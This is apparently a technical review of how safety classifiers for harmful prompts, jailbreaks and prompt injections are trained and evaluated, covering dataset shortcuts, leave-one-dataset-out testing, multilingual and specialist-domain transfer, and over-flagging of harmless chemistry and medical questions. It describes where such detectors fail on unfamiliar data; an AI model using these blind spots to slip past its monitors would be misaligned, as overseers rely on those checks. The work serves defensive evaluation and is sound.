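At the usual learning rates (the step sizes in training), full fine-tuning scored two to three points higher than LoRA when the models learned from labels alone. The team then searched for each method's best rate on the encoder and found that LoRA's usual rate was four times too high. With both rates tuned, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so the advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent difference between methods, or between models, may come from poorly chosen settings.

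The encoder was about four points better than the decoder under either method. Having the decoder write its verdict as a word instead of using a classification head changed its score by less than one point. Training it to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised LoRA's balanced accuracy by four points. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the reasons used in training, one for each label. Because the decoder wrote its reason after the verdict, the reason could not influence the verdict in use.

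To find out why, the team replaced the reasons with other text:

| What the decoder learned to write after the verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason from a different prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason from a different prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

Length alone didn't help, since adding a repeated sentence to the answer didn't improve the decoder. Informative sentences did, especially those about the prompt in question. The experiment was designed to test output format, but it also partly tested data, because a reason gives the model more information about an example than the label "unsafe" does. The true gain may be smaller than four points, because the decoder without reasons improved by 1.7 points at half the learning rate and the team didn't retune the version with reasons.

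Repeated runs also give an idea of how much chance can affect a comparison. The encoder's LoRA scores had a standard deviation of two points at the usual learning rate, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of almost three. Many published claims about guards are based on differences no larger than that.

### Does data matter more?

Tan and colleagues concluded that "localised data matters most", but in their own tests, changing the embedding affected results on Singlish at least as much as changing the data. The data they compared ranged from texts in foreign English to comments from the forums the classifier was built for, close to the widest gap a sensible developer would face, while the embeddings were all recent products marketed as multilingual. If they had included an older English-only embedding, the choice of model might have looked even more important.

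The three base models for CompanionGuard covered a much narrower range, so the seven-point gap between them is little guide to how a model a tenth of the size would perform. Almost any factor can look decisive if it is varied widely enough. In the Aegis experiment, changing only the learning rate moved the LoRA encoder's score between 68.0% and 86.9%. A fair comparison would vary each factor across the options a developer is considering and take their cost into account. Embeddings do well by that standard because replacing one requires no new labels.

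LionGuard 2's success with a small network also depends on the choice of embedding model. The network can't work without OpenAI's embedding model, which takes up most of the running time. The network learns to classify texts from the labels, but it can only use the differences between texts that the embedding preserves. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding was no better than some of its rivals at placing translations of the same sentence close together. They suspect that its greater length helps it preserve fine distinctions.

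A base model also depends on training data, most of it unlabelled. An embedding model that handles Singlish well was probably pretrained on similar text, and a developer who starts from Llama Guard 3 is also building on Meta's labels. In practice, developers often choose between paying for new labels and using a model that someone else has trained on more text or more relevant text.

The claim that data matters more than the model is most convincing for two kinds of data. Examples from the setting where the classifier is used can improve it far more than a modest increase in model size, as they did in Singapore. Well-chosen safe examples can also correct errors that a larger model would probably still make, such as flagging every message that quotes a slur. The evidence is much weaker for adding more examples of a kind the classifier has already seen.

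A developer can test this on a particular project by training both the current model and a stronger one, first on half of the labels and then on all of them. If doubling the labels helps more than changing the model, more labelling is probably the better investment. If neither helps, the training set may lack the right kind of text. Each of the four versions needs several runs to average out chance variation. For a small network like LionGuard 2's, which retrains in under two minutes once the embeddings are ready, five runs of all four versions would take less than 40 minutes.

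## Why do test scores overstate performance on unfamiliar data?

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the same datasets that supplied its training data. A classifier can do well on such a test by recognising which dataset an example came from, which doesn't help on new traffic. When researchers test on sources that weren't in the training data, scores often fall by ten points or more.

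### Recognising the source

Mosscap is a public dataset of attempts to make a language model reveal a password, so every example in it is an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) puts the same instruction to keep the password secret before each attempt. Its safe examples include office emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can separate these two datasets perfectly by looking for the instruction or an email header, without learning anything about attacks. A classifier that relies on the header will then score an attack hidden in an email as safer.

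Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in unfamiliar data. Once a classifier relies on a shortcut, its training errors are close to zero, so further training does little to make it learn better features. Randomly splitting the dataset into training and test examples doesn't expose the problem, because the shortcut works equally well on both.

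Datasets with both safe and unsafe examples weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. If 90% of one dataset's examples are unsafe but only 30% of another's, the source is still a strong clue to the label.

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts were direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker plants in an email or other text for a language model to read). Fomin merged a small password dataset into another of the datasets, Mosscap, which left 17 for most of the tests. Six contained only attacks, five only safe prompts, and six both.

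A classifier could perform well using only the source of each prompt. If it ignored the prompt's content and used the share of attacks in the prompt's dataset as its score, it would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUC of 0.97, based on the published dataset sizes and shares of attacks.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits the pooled examples at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out:

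$$\text{LODO}_i = M\bigl(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of datasets, $D_i$ is the dataset left out, $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on the others, and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy. Machine-learning researchers already used this kind of test in other fields.

The AUCs below pool the predictions for all the datasets.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Published gap in points |
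|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures is slightly off. For Llama, the fall in AUC means the probe ranks a random attack below a random safe prompt 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

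Six of the datasets come with official test portions. These were no better than random splits at revealing the problem, since the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on them. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test portion with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Official test portion | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
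|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so small differences between the columns mean little. But a 20-point gap on more than 10,000 Mosscap prompts is too large to be due to sampling chance.

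Leaving a dataset out of training can also make a classifier look worse than it would be in use. Without Enron, most of the emails left in Fomin's training data contain attacks, because they come from two prompt-injection datasets. The probe may then learn to associate emails with attacks, which would help explain why it flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. A developer who keeps Enron in the training set would avoid some of those false alarms.

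The test can also be too easy if another dataset closely resembles the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probe's accuracy on this category was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were left out. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them safe, had exact copies in another dataset. Removing the copies would, if anything, have widened the gap between the two kinds of test.

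### Which features depend on one dataset?

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play or email formatting. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and checked how its weights changed when a dataset was missing. The measure is called coefficient retention:

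$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature's weight is 0.8 in the full classifier, 0.76 without Enron and 0.2 without Mosscap. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.25. If no other dataset gives a lower ratio, the feature's retention is 0.25, which means its apparent usefulness depends mostly on Mosscap.

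Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from safe prompts. The other six looked useful because they were active much more often on attacks, but they lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was missing. One kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. Comparing how often a feature appears in safe and unsafe examples would not have identified these six as shortcuts.

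Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap supplies almost all the password attacks in the collection, so a feature that represents "asks for a secret password" would lose weight without Mosscap, even though the feature is a real sign of an attack. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, and some of them may also be real signs of an attack.

The datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier correctly identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations. Random guessing would be correct 5.6% of the time.

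### Remedies that did not help

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The table below shows how each changed average accuracy on datasets left out of training. Fomin used Llama for the first six and Gemma for the last.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Domain adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
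| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing safe and unsafe examples in each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Removing the identifying directions failed because they also carry information about safety. Removing them raised accuracy on a set of malicious emails by 21 points but lowered it on a set of injections by 34. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference.

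Domain adversarial training helped Markov and colleagues, who had unlabelled samples of the traffic they wanted the classifier to work on. In Fomin's test, training included no samples from the new dataset, so the method could only make the training datasets more alike, which doesn't guarantee that the next one will resemble them. Fomin's result is therefore no reason for a developer with unlabelled traffic to give up on the method. Fomin also tried only a limited range of settings and found the results unstable between runs.

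### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts?

Shortcuts probably explain only part of the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, its AUC on mixed datasets left out of training changed by 0.1 points. Other features carried much the same information, so the experiment doesn't show whether shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do.

The gap was also large on datasets with both safe and unsafe prompts, where a prompt's source alone doesn't determine its label. On five of these, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training than in cross-validation. Some of that difference may come from labelling policy. A classifier trained on part of Jayavibhav can learn where its labellers drew the line between a strange request and an attack, information it doesn't get when the dataset is left out.

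Rules about what counts as an attack can affect a detector's score. BIPIA is a set of instructions hidden in emails and other documents. Before testing three injection detectors, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, dropped many of its "attacks" because they were ordinary requests, such as to recommend a book, that a guard might be right to let through. Fomin doesn't mention a similar filter. BIPIA supplied 15,000 of the 105,000 prompts in Fomin's collection and had the lowest AUC of the six mixed datasets, at 0.655. ProtectAI's injection detector caught none of the direct harmful requests in the collection, but a plain request for bomb-making instructions isn't an injection.

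Fomin did not relabel each left-out dataset under a single written policy and repeat the test, so the results do not separate the effect of labelling policy from the effect of unfamiliar content. Ordinary mistakes in the test labels also lower the scores, though they affect both kinds of test.

The pooled AUC is a further complication because it compares scores from 17 different classifiers. If the classifier trained without Enron generally gives higher scores than the one trained without Mosscap, an Enron email can outrank a Mosscap attack even though neither classifier ranks its own test prompts badly. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so score levels did vary. This variation may also explain why, at the standard threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset called InjecAgent, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model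 caught none.

### Do fine-tuned guards have the same problem?

Fomin's study covers attacks on language models, not ordinary hate speech or self-harm, and nearly all its experiments use probes. Studies of fine-tuned classifiers also find large drops in performance, although they use a few fixed outside tests instead of leaving out each dataset in turn.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) make the closest comparison in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They fine-tuned two text encoders, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, on 694 prompts from three datasets, then tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Alderete and colleagues tested their Aegis 2.0 classifiers on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, and on real messages from ToxicChat. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails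 Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten released guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones.

| Classifier | Measure | Familiar or public data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (Akinrele and Gowda) | AUC | 0.986 | 0.854 |
| DeBERTa (Akinrele and Gowda) | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 74% | 34% |
| RoBERTa (Akinrele and Gowda) | AUC | 0.982 | 0.868 |
| Best encoder (Alderete and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 84.6% | 69.6% (WildJailbreak), 82.4% (ToxicChat) |
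| Qwen3Guard 8B (Young) | Accuracy | 91.0% | 33.8% |

The fall in AUC for both encoders is similar to Fomin's results. DeBERTa's recall of 74% is much less certain, because the familiar test had only 40 safe prompts. A 1% false-positive rate allows none of them to be flagged, so the recall figure depends entirely on the highest-scoring safe prompt.

Alderete and colleagues' encoder lost 15 points on WildJailbreak but only two on ToxicChat. It beat the untrained eight-billion-parameter model on Aegis 2.0 but fell behind it on WildJailbreak. The untrained model scored 76.8% on Aegis 2.0 and 77.7% on WildJailbreak. A ranking of classifiers can therefore reverse on unfamiliar data.

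The 57-point gap Young found for Qwen3Guard is harder to interpret, partly because only 10 of the new prompts were safe, compared with at least 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that passed 98% of safe prompts and caught 20% of harmful ones in both sets would score 50% on the public set and 25% on the new one. This can't fully explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because its scores imply that the share of harmful prompts it caught dropped from at least 83% to at most 36%. But many of the new prompts were harmful requests disguised as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder as well as new. Young suspects that the guards had seen the public prompts in training, but the experiment can't confirm this. The gap for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models was only 6.5 points.

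Classifiers don't always perform much worse on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes and similar small classifiers trained on WildGuardMix carried over "relatively well" to three other datasets, which differed in style and policy. WildGuardMix contains many kinds of safe and unsafe prompts, so a classifier trained on it can't do well by recognising a single source.

### Designing a sound test

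A good test needs sources that contributed nothing to training, each with both safe and unsafe examples. Akinrele and Gowda's main outside test took all its harmful prompts from one source and all its harmless ones from another, so a classifier could score higher just by detecting differences in style. On another of their tests, which paired injections from one source with harmless lookalikes from another, a simple model that uses only words and two-word phrases had the best F1. Differences in vocabulary between the two sources may have revealed the labels.

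Developers also have to remove copies and near-copies before they split the data. In Aegis 2.0, Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of 1,964 test examples repeated a prompt from the training set, 34 of them with a different label. *Gate AI* (2026), which tests an attack detector on 16 public benchmarks, includes a check that keeps different versions of the same prompt on the same side of the split, as Astroware did for HaloGuard. Training a linear probe with each dataset left out in turn takes minutes per run. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter guard 17 times would cost about $85, based on the earlier estimate of roughly $5 per run for a training set the size of Aegis 2.0.

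Some of the test data should come from a later period than the training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have hidden this decline by putting early and late jailbreaks in both the training and test sets. Even 5.5% may be too low, because the harmless prompts came from WildChat and the jailbreaks from two other collections, so the detector could have learned to recognise the source.

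Retraining a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This works while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector misses a completely new kind, it will label those prompts safe, and retraining on those labels will reinforce the error.

Developers should also compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate. With the standard threshold, Fomin's probe caught 71% of jailbreaks from unseen datasets and flagged 6.8% of safe prompts. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.4% of safe prompts, it caught 20% of the jailbreaks.

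Researchers can fix the false-positive rate on each test or on only one dataset. For their recall figures, Akinrele and Gowda chose a new threshold for each test so that the classifier flagged 1% of that test's safe prompts. This measures how well the classifier could do if somebody adjusted it to the new data. Biswas instead chose a threshold for each detector on one dataset and kept it for all the others, which is closer to what happens in a product. The share of missed attacks then ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

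Even a trivial change to the input can shift a classifier's scores while its threshold stays fixed. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes probes on a small Llama model that missed 2.4% of harmful prompts with thresholds set for 1% false positives. Changing the date in the model's instructions raised that share to as much as 4.4%. A developer should therefore report both recall and the false-positive rate on each new source.

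Developers can't use public datasets to measure how often a classifier will interrupt ordinary users, so the safe examples in the test set need to come from real traffic. When testing Gemini's probes, Kramár and colleagues included user messages with personal details removed. They also chose thresholds using data that differed from the test sets, and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. A company without its own traffic can use released chat logs until it has some, provided it didn't train the classifier on them.

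The results for each source should be published separately, because an average can hide poor results on some of them. Fomin's Llama probe had an average accuracy of 81.8% on unseen datasets, but it missed 57% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Large sets of easy safe prompts raised the average, including Dolly, where the probe scored 99.6%.

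## Do classifiers carry over to other languages and specialist subjects?

A safety classifier often works in a language or subject missing from its safety training, as long as its base model already handles that language or subject well. Failures have two common causes. First, the classifier may process the text poorly. For example, a classifier that handles Tamil badly can miss a Tamil threat it would catch in English. Second, its training may not have covered what counts as harmful in that language or subject. A classifier that handles English well can still let through a request for help with trading ahead of a client's order if none of its training examples involved financial crime. A stronger base model can fix the first problem, while the second usually requires new labelled examples.

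### Languages absent from the safety training

LionGuard 2's training set has little or no text written entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. These languages appear only as words mixed into Singlish. Tan and colleagues tested the classifier in all four languages on three sets of Singaporean examples:

| F1 | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 0.881 | 0.878 or 0.784 | 0.784 or 0.878 | 0.666 |
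| SGHateCheck | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.921 | 0.645 |
| SGToxicGuard | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.715 |

The classifier carried over well to Chinese and Malay but much less well to Tamil, where at least one competitor beat it on every test. The RabakBench scores for Chinese and Malay are swapped between two of the team's tables, but the classifier did well in both languages whichever table is correct.

The embedding explains a large part of the difference. When the team replaced OpenAI's embedding with Cohere's embed-v4.0 and kept the training data the same, F1 on RabakBench fell from 0.881 to 0.611 in Singlish but from 0.666 to 0.038 in Tamil. Cohere's embedding represented English sentences and their Tamil translations very differently. Their average cosine similarity was 0.351, compared with 0.661 for Chinese translations (1 would mean that the embeddings point in the same direction).

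In a single-layer classifier with embeddings of equal magnitude, training on a labelled English text shifts the score of a translation with a similarity of 0.351 only about a third as much as the score of the original. High similarity doesn't guarantee good performance, though. Snowflake's Arctic embedding had a similarity of 0.739 for Tamil, but the classifier built on it reached an F1 of only 0.417.

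A large multilingual model's safety training can carry over almost completely to another language. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on model responses from WildGuard's test, in English and in a Polish translation. Polish isn't one of the eight languages the model officially supports, but it scored 0.784 in Polish and 0.789 in English. These scores, like the others from this team, average the F1 for safe and unsafe texts. After the team fine-tuned the model on their full Polish training set, it scored 0.836 in both languages, so training on Polish labels also improved its English score.

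HerBERT, a small Polish encoder, carried over to English much less well than Llama Guard 3. Both were trained on the same Polish data, but when the team's own Polish test was translated into English, HerBERT's score fell from 0.935 to 0.638, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 0.938 to 0.832. HerBERT did worse because it could barely process English.

### A small Polish encoder against a multilingual guard

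HerBERT, trained only on the 6,487 manually checked examples, scored 0.927 on the team's Polish test. PolyGuard-Qwen, a seven-billion-parameter guard trained on 17 languages, scored 0.924. The gap was wider on a version of the test with typing errors, missing accents and scanning mistakes, where HerBERT scored 0.913 and PolyGuard-Qwen 0.882.

The first difference is too small to be meaningful on a test of 900 texts. The second is more likely to be real, but HerBERT had an advantage on both tests because its training examples came from the same collection as the test texts and were labelled by the same annotators. PolyGuard-Qwen was not trained on texts from that collection or on those annotators' labels.

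The result is still useful to a developer who works in one language, because a small encoder for that language can match a much larger guard model on the kind of text it was trained for, and it costs far less to run. But the small encoder is a poor choice if users switch to English mid-conversation.

### Can translation supply the missing examples?

Tan and colleagues tried to improve LionGuard 2 by having GPT-4o mini translate their Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. They report that the translations lowered F1, and publish the scores for Tamil:

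| Training texts | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Singlish, with Malay and Tamil translations | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Tamil translations only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Final mix: 85% Singlish, 15% English | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that the translation model struggled with toxic content, either losing the toxicity or misunderstanding the context. If an insult becomes a mild remark in translation but keeps its "unsafe" label, the classifier learns from a wrong label. With enough of these errors, the classifier has no consistent pattern to learn and tends to predict the most common label, which is "safe" in LionGuard 2's data.

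Training on English text improved the classifier's performance in Tamil more than training on Tamil translations did. The English examples had reliable wording, and the embedding let the classifier apply some of what it learned from them to Tamil.

Adding translated Polish examples improved HerBERT's score on the translated WildGuard test by more than 0.10, as described in the section on quantity. But the same translation program had produced both the added examples and the test, so part of the gain may have come from HerBERT learning that program's style. On texts that language models had written directly in Polish, the score barely changed. Polish is also easier for translation software than Tamil, and most of WildGuard's prompts are in ordinary English rather than slang.

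Astroware translated far more text for HaloGuard, whose training set covers 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes several ways in which the translations went wrong:

- **Refusals:** A model asked to translate a request into Swahili refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English refusals let the answer into the data. Astroware now compares each translation's embedding with those of 16 typical refusals. Refusals in other languages had similarities of 0.85–0.95 and real translations 0.40–0.61, so it discards anything above 0.72.
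- **Loops:** One model repeated itself in over 27% of its Yoruba output. A second filter removes translations with too few distinct words or too many repeated phrases.
- **Tone:** Models turned slang and fragments into polished prose. Astroware has the translator name the tone of the original first and then keep to it.
- **Softened requests:** A second model checks that a harmful request is still harmful after translation, except in three African languages where this check proved unreliable.

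None of these filters would reliably catch a fluent translation that misses a local insult. Avoiding such errors requires having native speakers check the translations or using text they wrote themselves.

### How a language becomes a false sign of danger

In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence, because every Chinese text in its training data was harmful.

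This follows from the training rule. Suppose the classifier adds a number $c$ to the raw score of any Chinese text. Each Chinese example changes $c$ by $\eta\,(y-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ is the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and $p$ is the prediction. If every Chinese example is unsafe, every change is positive and $c$ can only rise. A safe Chinese example changes $c$ by $-\eta\,p$, which lowers it. With both kinds in the data, $c$ settles where the average prediction for the Chinese examples equals the share of them that are unsafe.

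Astroware therefore translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless twin. It also had to limit the number of safe translations, because too many of them lowered recall on harmful English prompts. The finished guards had these error rates:

| Languages | Safe prompts flagged, 0.8 billion parameters | Safe prompts flagged, 4 billion | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8 billion | Harmful prompts missed, 4 billion |
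|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the repair partial and compares these rates with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from different tests. On this test, the smaller guard flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts, about the same share as for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. An unfamiliar script alone no longer seems to make the guard flag a prompt.

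The last two rows have a serious problem: they probably cover only Hindi and Thai. The published averages are consistent with the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If so, the table has no results for the other 12 languages in these two groups that HaloGuard was trained on, or for the seven African languages in its training data.

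Poor translations of the harmless prompts are a more likely cause of the guard's over-flagging in Indic and Southeast Asian languages than thin coverage, which Astroware blames, though nobody has tested this. Astroware did not check whether harmless translations kept their meaning, reasoning that a softened harmless request is still harmless. Its evidence for thin coverage is that only 28.7% of the Indic training examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones are harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the guard did much better. A shortage of harmful examples should also make a classifier flag fewer prompts.

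### Specialist examples for finance, medicine and law

A classifier can also miss harmful requests on unfamiliar subjects, even in a language it handles well. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with deception, but a general-purpose classifier may not flag the request.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, describe a guard for finance, medicine and law by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank. They built its specialist data as follows:

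1. A program collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories.
2. It removed people, organisations and places. GPT-4o then picked out terms that somebody could use in a harmful request.
3. Three people voted on the remaining terms and kept 2,646.
4. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts about each term, using the opening of its Wikipedia article, and harmless ones based on Wikipedia documents.
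5. Three language models from different companies explained and labelled each prompt. The team kept a prompt only if at least two models chose exactly the same category, which removed 1,267 of 26,460.
6. The team removed near-duplicates, leaving 22,182 prompts.
7. An older Mistral model answered selected prompts, and a Gemma model wrote refusals.

The training set combines 19,907 of these specialist examples with 36,746 general ones. The other 2,275 specialist examples form the test set.

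Choi and colleagues call the process much cheaper than hiring specialists but give no price. At the $1.50 per specialist decision assumed earlier for the imaginary labelling project, three specialist decisions on each of the 22,182 prompts would cost about $100,000. The team instead had three bank employees, all co-authors, check the 964 finance items in the test set, which would cost about $4,300 at the same rate.

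On this test, ExpGuard had an F1 of 0.933 for prompts, 8.9 points ahead of WildGuard, its closest competitor. For responses, it had an F1 of 0.927, 15.3 points ahead of WildGuard and 5.5 points ahead of the closest competitor, one of Nvidia's earlier Aegis guards, which scored 0.872.

The team also trained a version without the specialist examples:

| F1 on ExpGuard's test | Prompts | Responses |
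|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| ExpGuard without specialist examples | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.774 |

The specialist examples account for nearly all of the lead on prompts and almost none of the lead on responses. This may be because the same two models also generated responses for the general training examples. A guard could learn from those how each model complies or refuses, and recognise the same patterns in answers about finance.

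The test also resembles the training data in other ways, because both came from the same list of terms and the same three models labelled them. Specialists checked only the finance items, and they could see the models' label for each one. They agreed with these labels very closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for prompts), but they might have agreed less if they had labelled the prompts blind.

The medical labels are more doubtful. One generated prompt asks how to perform Durkan's test, in which a doctor presses on the wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models classified it as unqualified professional advice, which is enough to make it "harmful" under the team's voting rule. A guard trained on such labels would block similar questions from a hospital's own medical students.

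### Eight domains, 19 guards

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general guards on a wider range of subjects: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, programming, cybersecurity and government regulation. The benchmark is unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard models. The team collected more than 150 real policies, such as platform rules and bar association guidance, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models then wrote examples that break each rule and safe examples on the same topic.

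The table shows F1 for four of the 19 guards. MD-Judge 2 comes from a research group called OpenSafetyLab.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Education | Programming | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.638 | 0.850 |
| WildGuard | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.550 | 0.802 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.769 | 0.656 | 0.779 | 0.565 | 0.891 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.585 | 0.566 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.835 |

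Every guard in the table performed fairly well on cybersecurity and poorly on programming, where a rule might concern insecure code or biased software. Llama Guard 4's score in law overstates its performance. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50%, the same as flagging at random, because half the test examples were unsafe. WildGuard's precision in law was about 95%, but it missed over a third of the unsafe examples.

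A guard can score low while applying its own policy correctly, because a benchmark may count requests as harmful that the policy allows. For example, a guard whose policy has no rule against cheating in exams should let requests for help with cheating through. Several older moderation services scored close to zero on both this benchmark and ExpGuard's test for the same reason. They detect hate, violence and similar content, and a politely worded question about tax evasion contains none of these.

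The results for Instagram's rules suggest that the guards' errors come more from a lack of training examples than from poor reading comprehension. Averaged over the 19 guards, F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, which is no harder to understand. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 with the first generation of Llama Guard to 0.692 with the fourth. Meta changed both the base model and the training data over that time, but the first Llama Guard could already read English, so poor comprehension probably wasn't the main reason for its low score.

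Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards are not always better, partly because the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423). This comparison is misleading because the smaller model's precision and recall were both close to 50% in almost every domain, which is no better than random guessing. On a balanced test, random guessing gets an F1 of 0.50, which is higher than the score of a guard that works but flags too little. The comparison between two Granite Guardian models is more convincing, since both clearly worked and the smaller one averaged 0.774 against 0.749 for the larger.

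### Advanced chemistry looks dangerous

Unfamiliar subjects also cause false alarms. The chemical-weapons classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. The rate was 1.5% on MMLU, an easier test of school and university subjects.

Few harmless training examples resemble a question about the product of a five-step synthesis, but such a question shares vocabulary with questions about making a nerve agent. A model that can't follow the reactions can judge the question only by its vocabulary.

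Larger classifiers did better. Adding harmless graduate-level questions to the training data might also have helped, but the team did not report trying it. The errors barely affect the overall refusal rate because few people ask a chatbot such questions, but a classifier that blocks a quarter of difficult questions is close to useless for a research chemist.

### Which gaps need data, and which need a better model?

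A developer can often find out why a classifier fails in another language or specialist subject by rewriting the texts it gets wrong. Someone who knows both languages can translate a Tamil message into English, and a finance question about "haircuts" can be restated without jargon. If the classifier gets the rewritten version right, the language or jargon of the original probably caused the error. If it still gets the text wrong, the classifier probably needs new training examples or a different policy.

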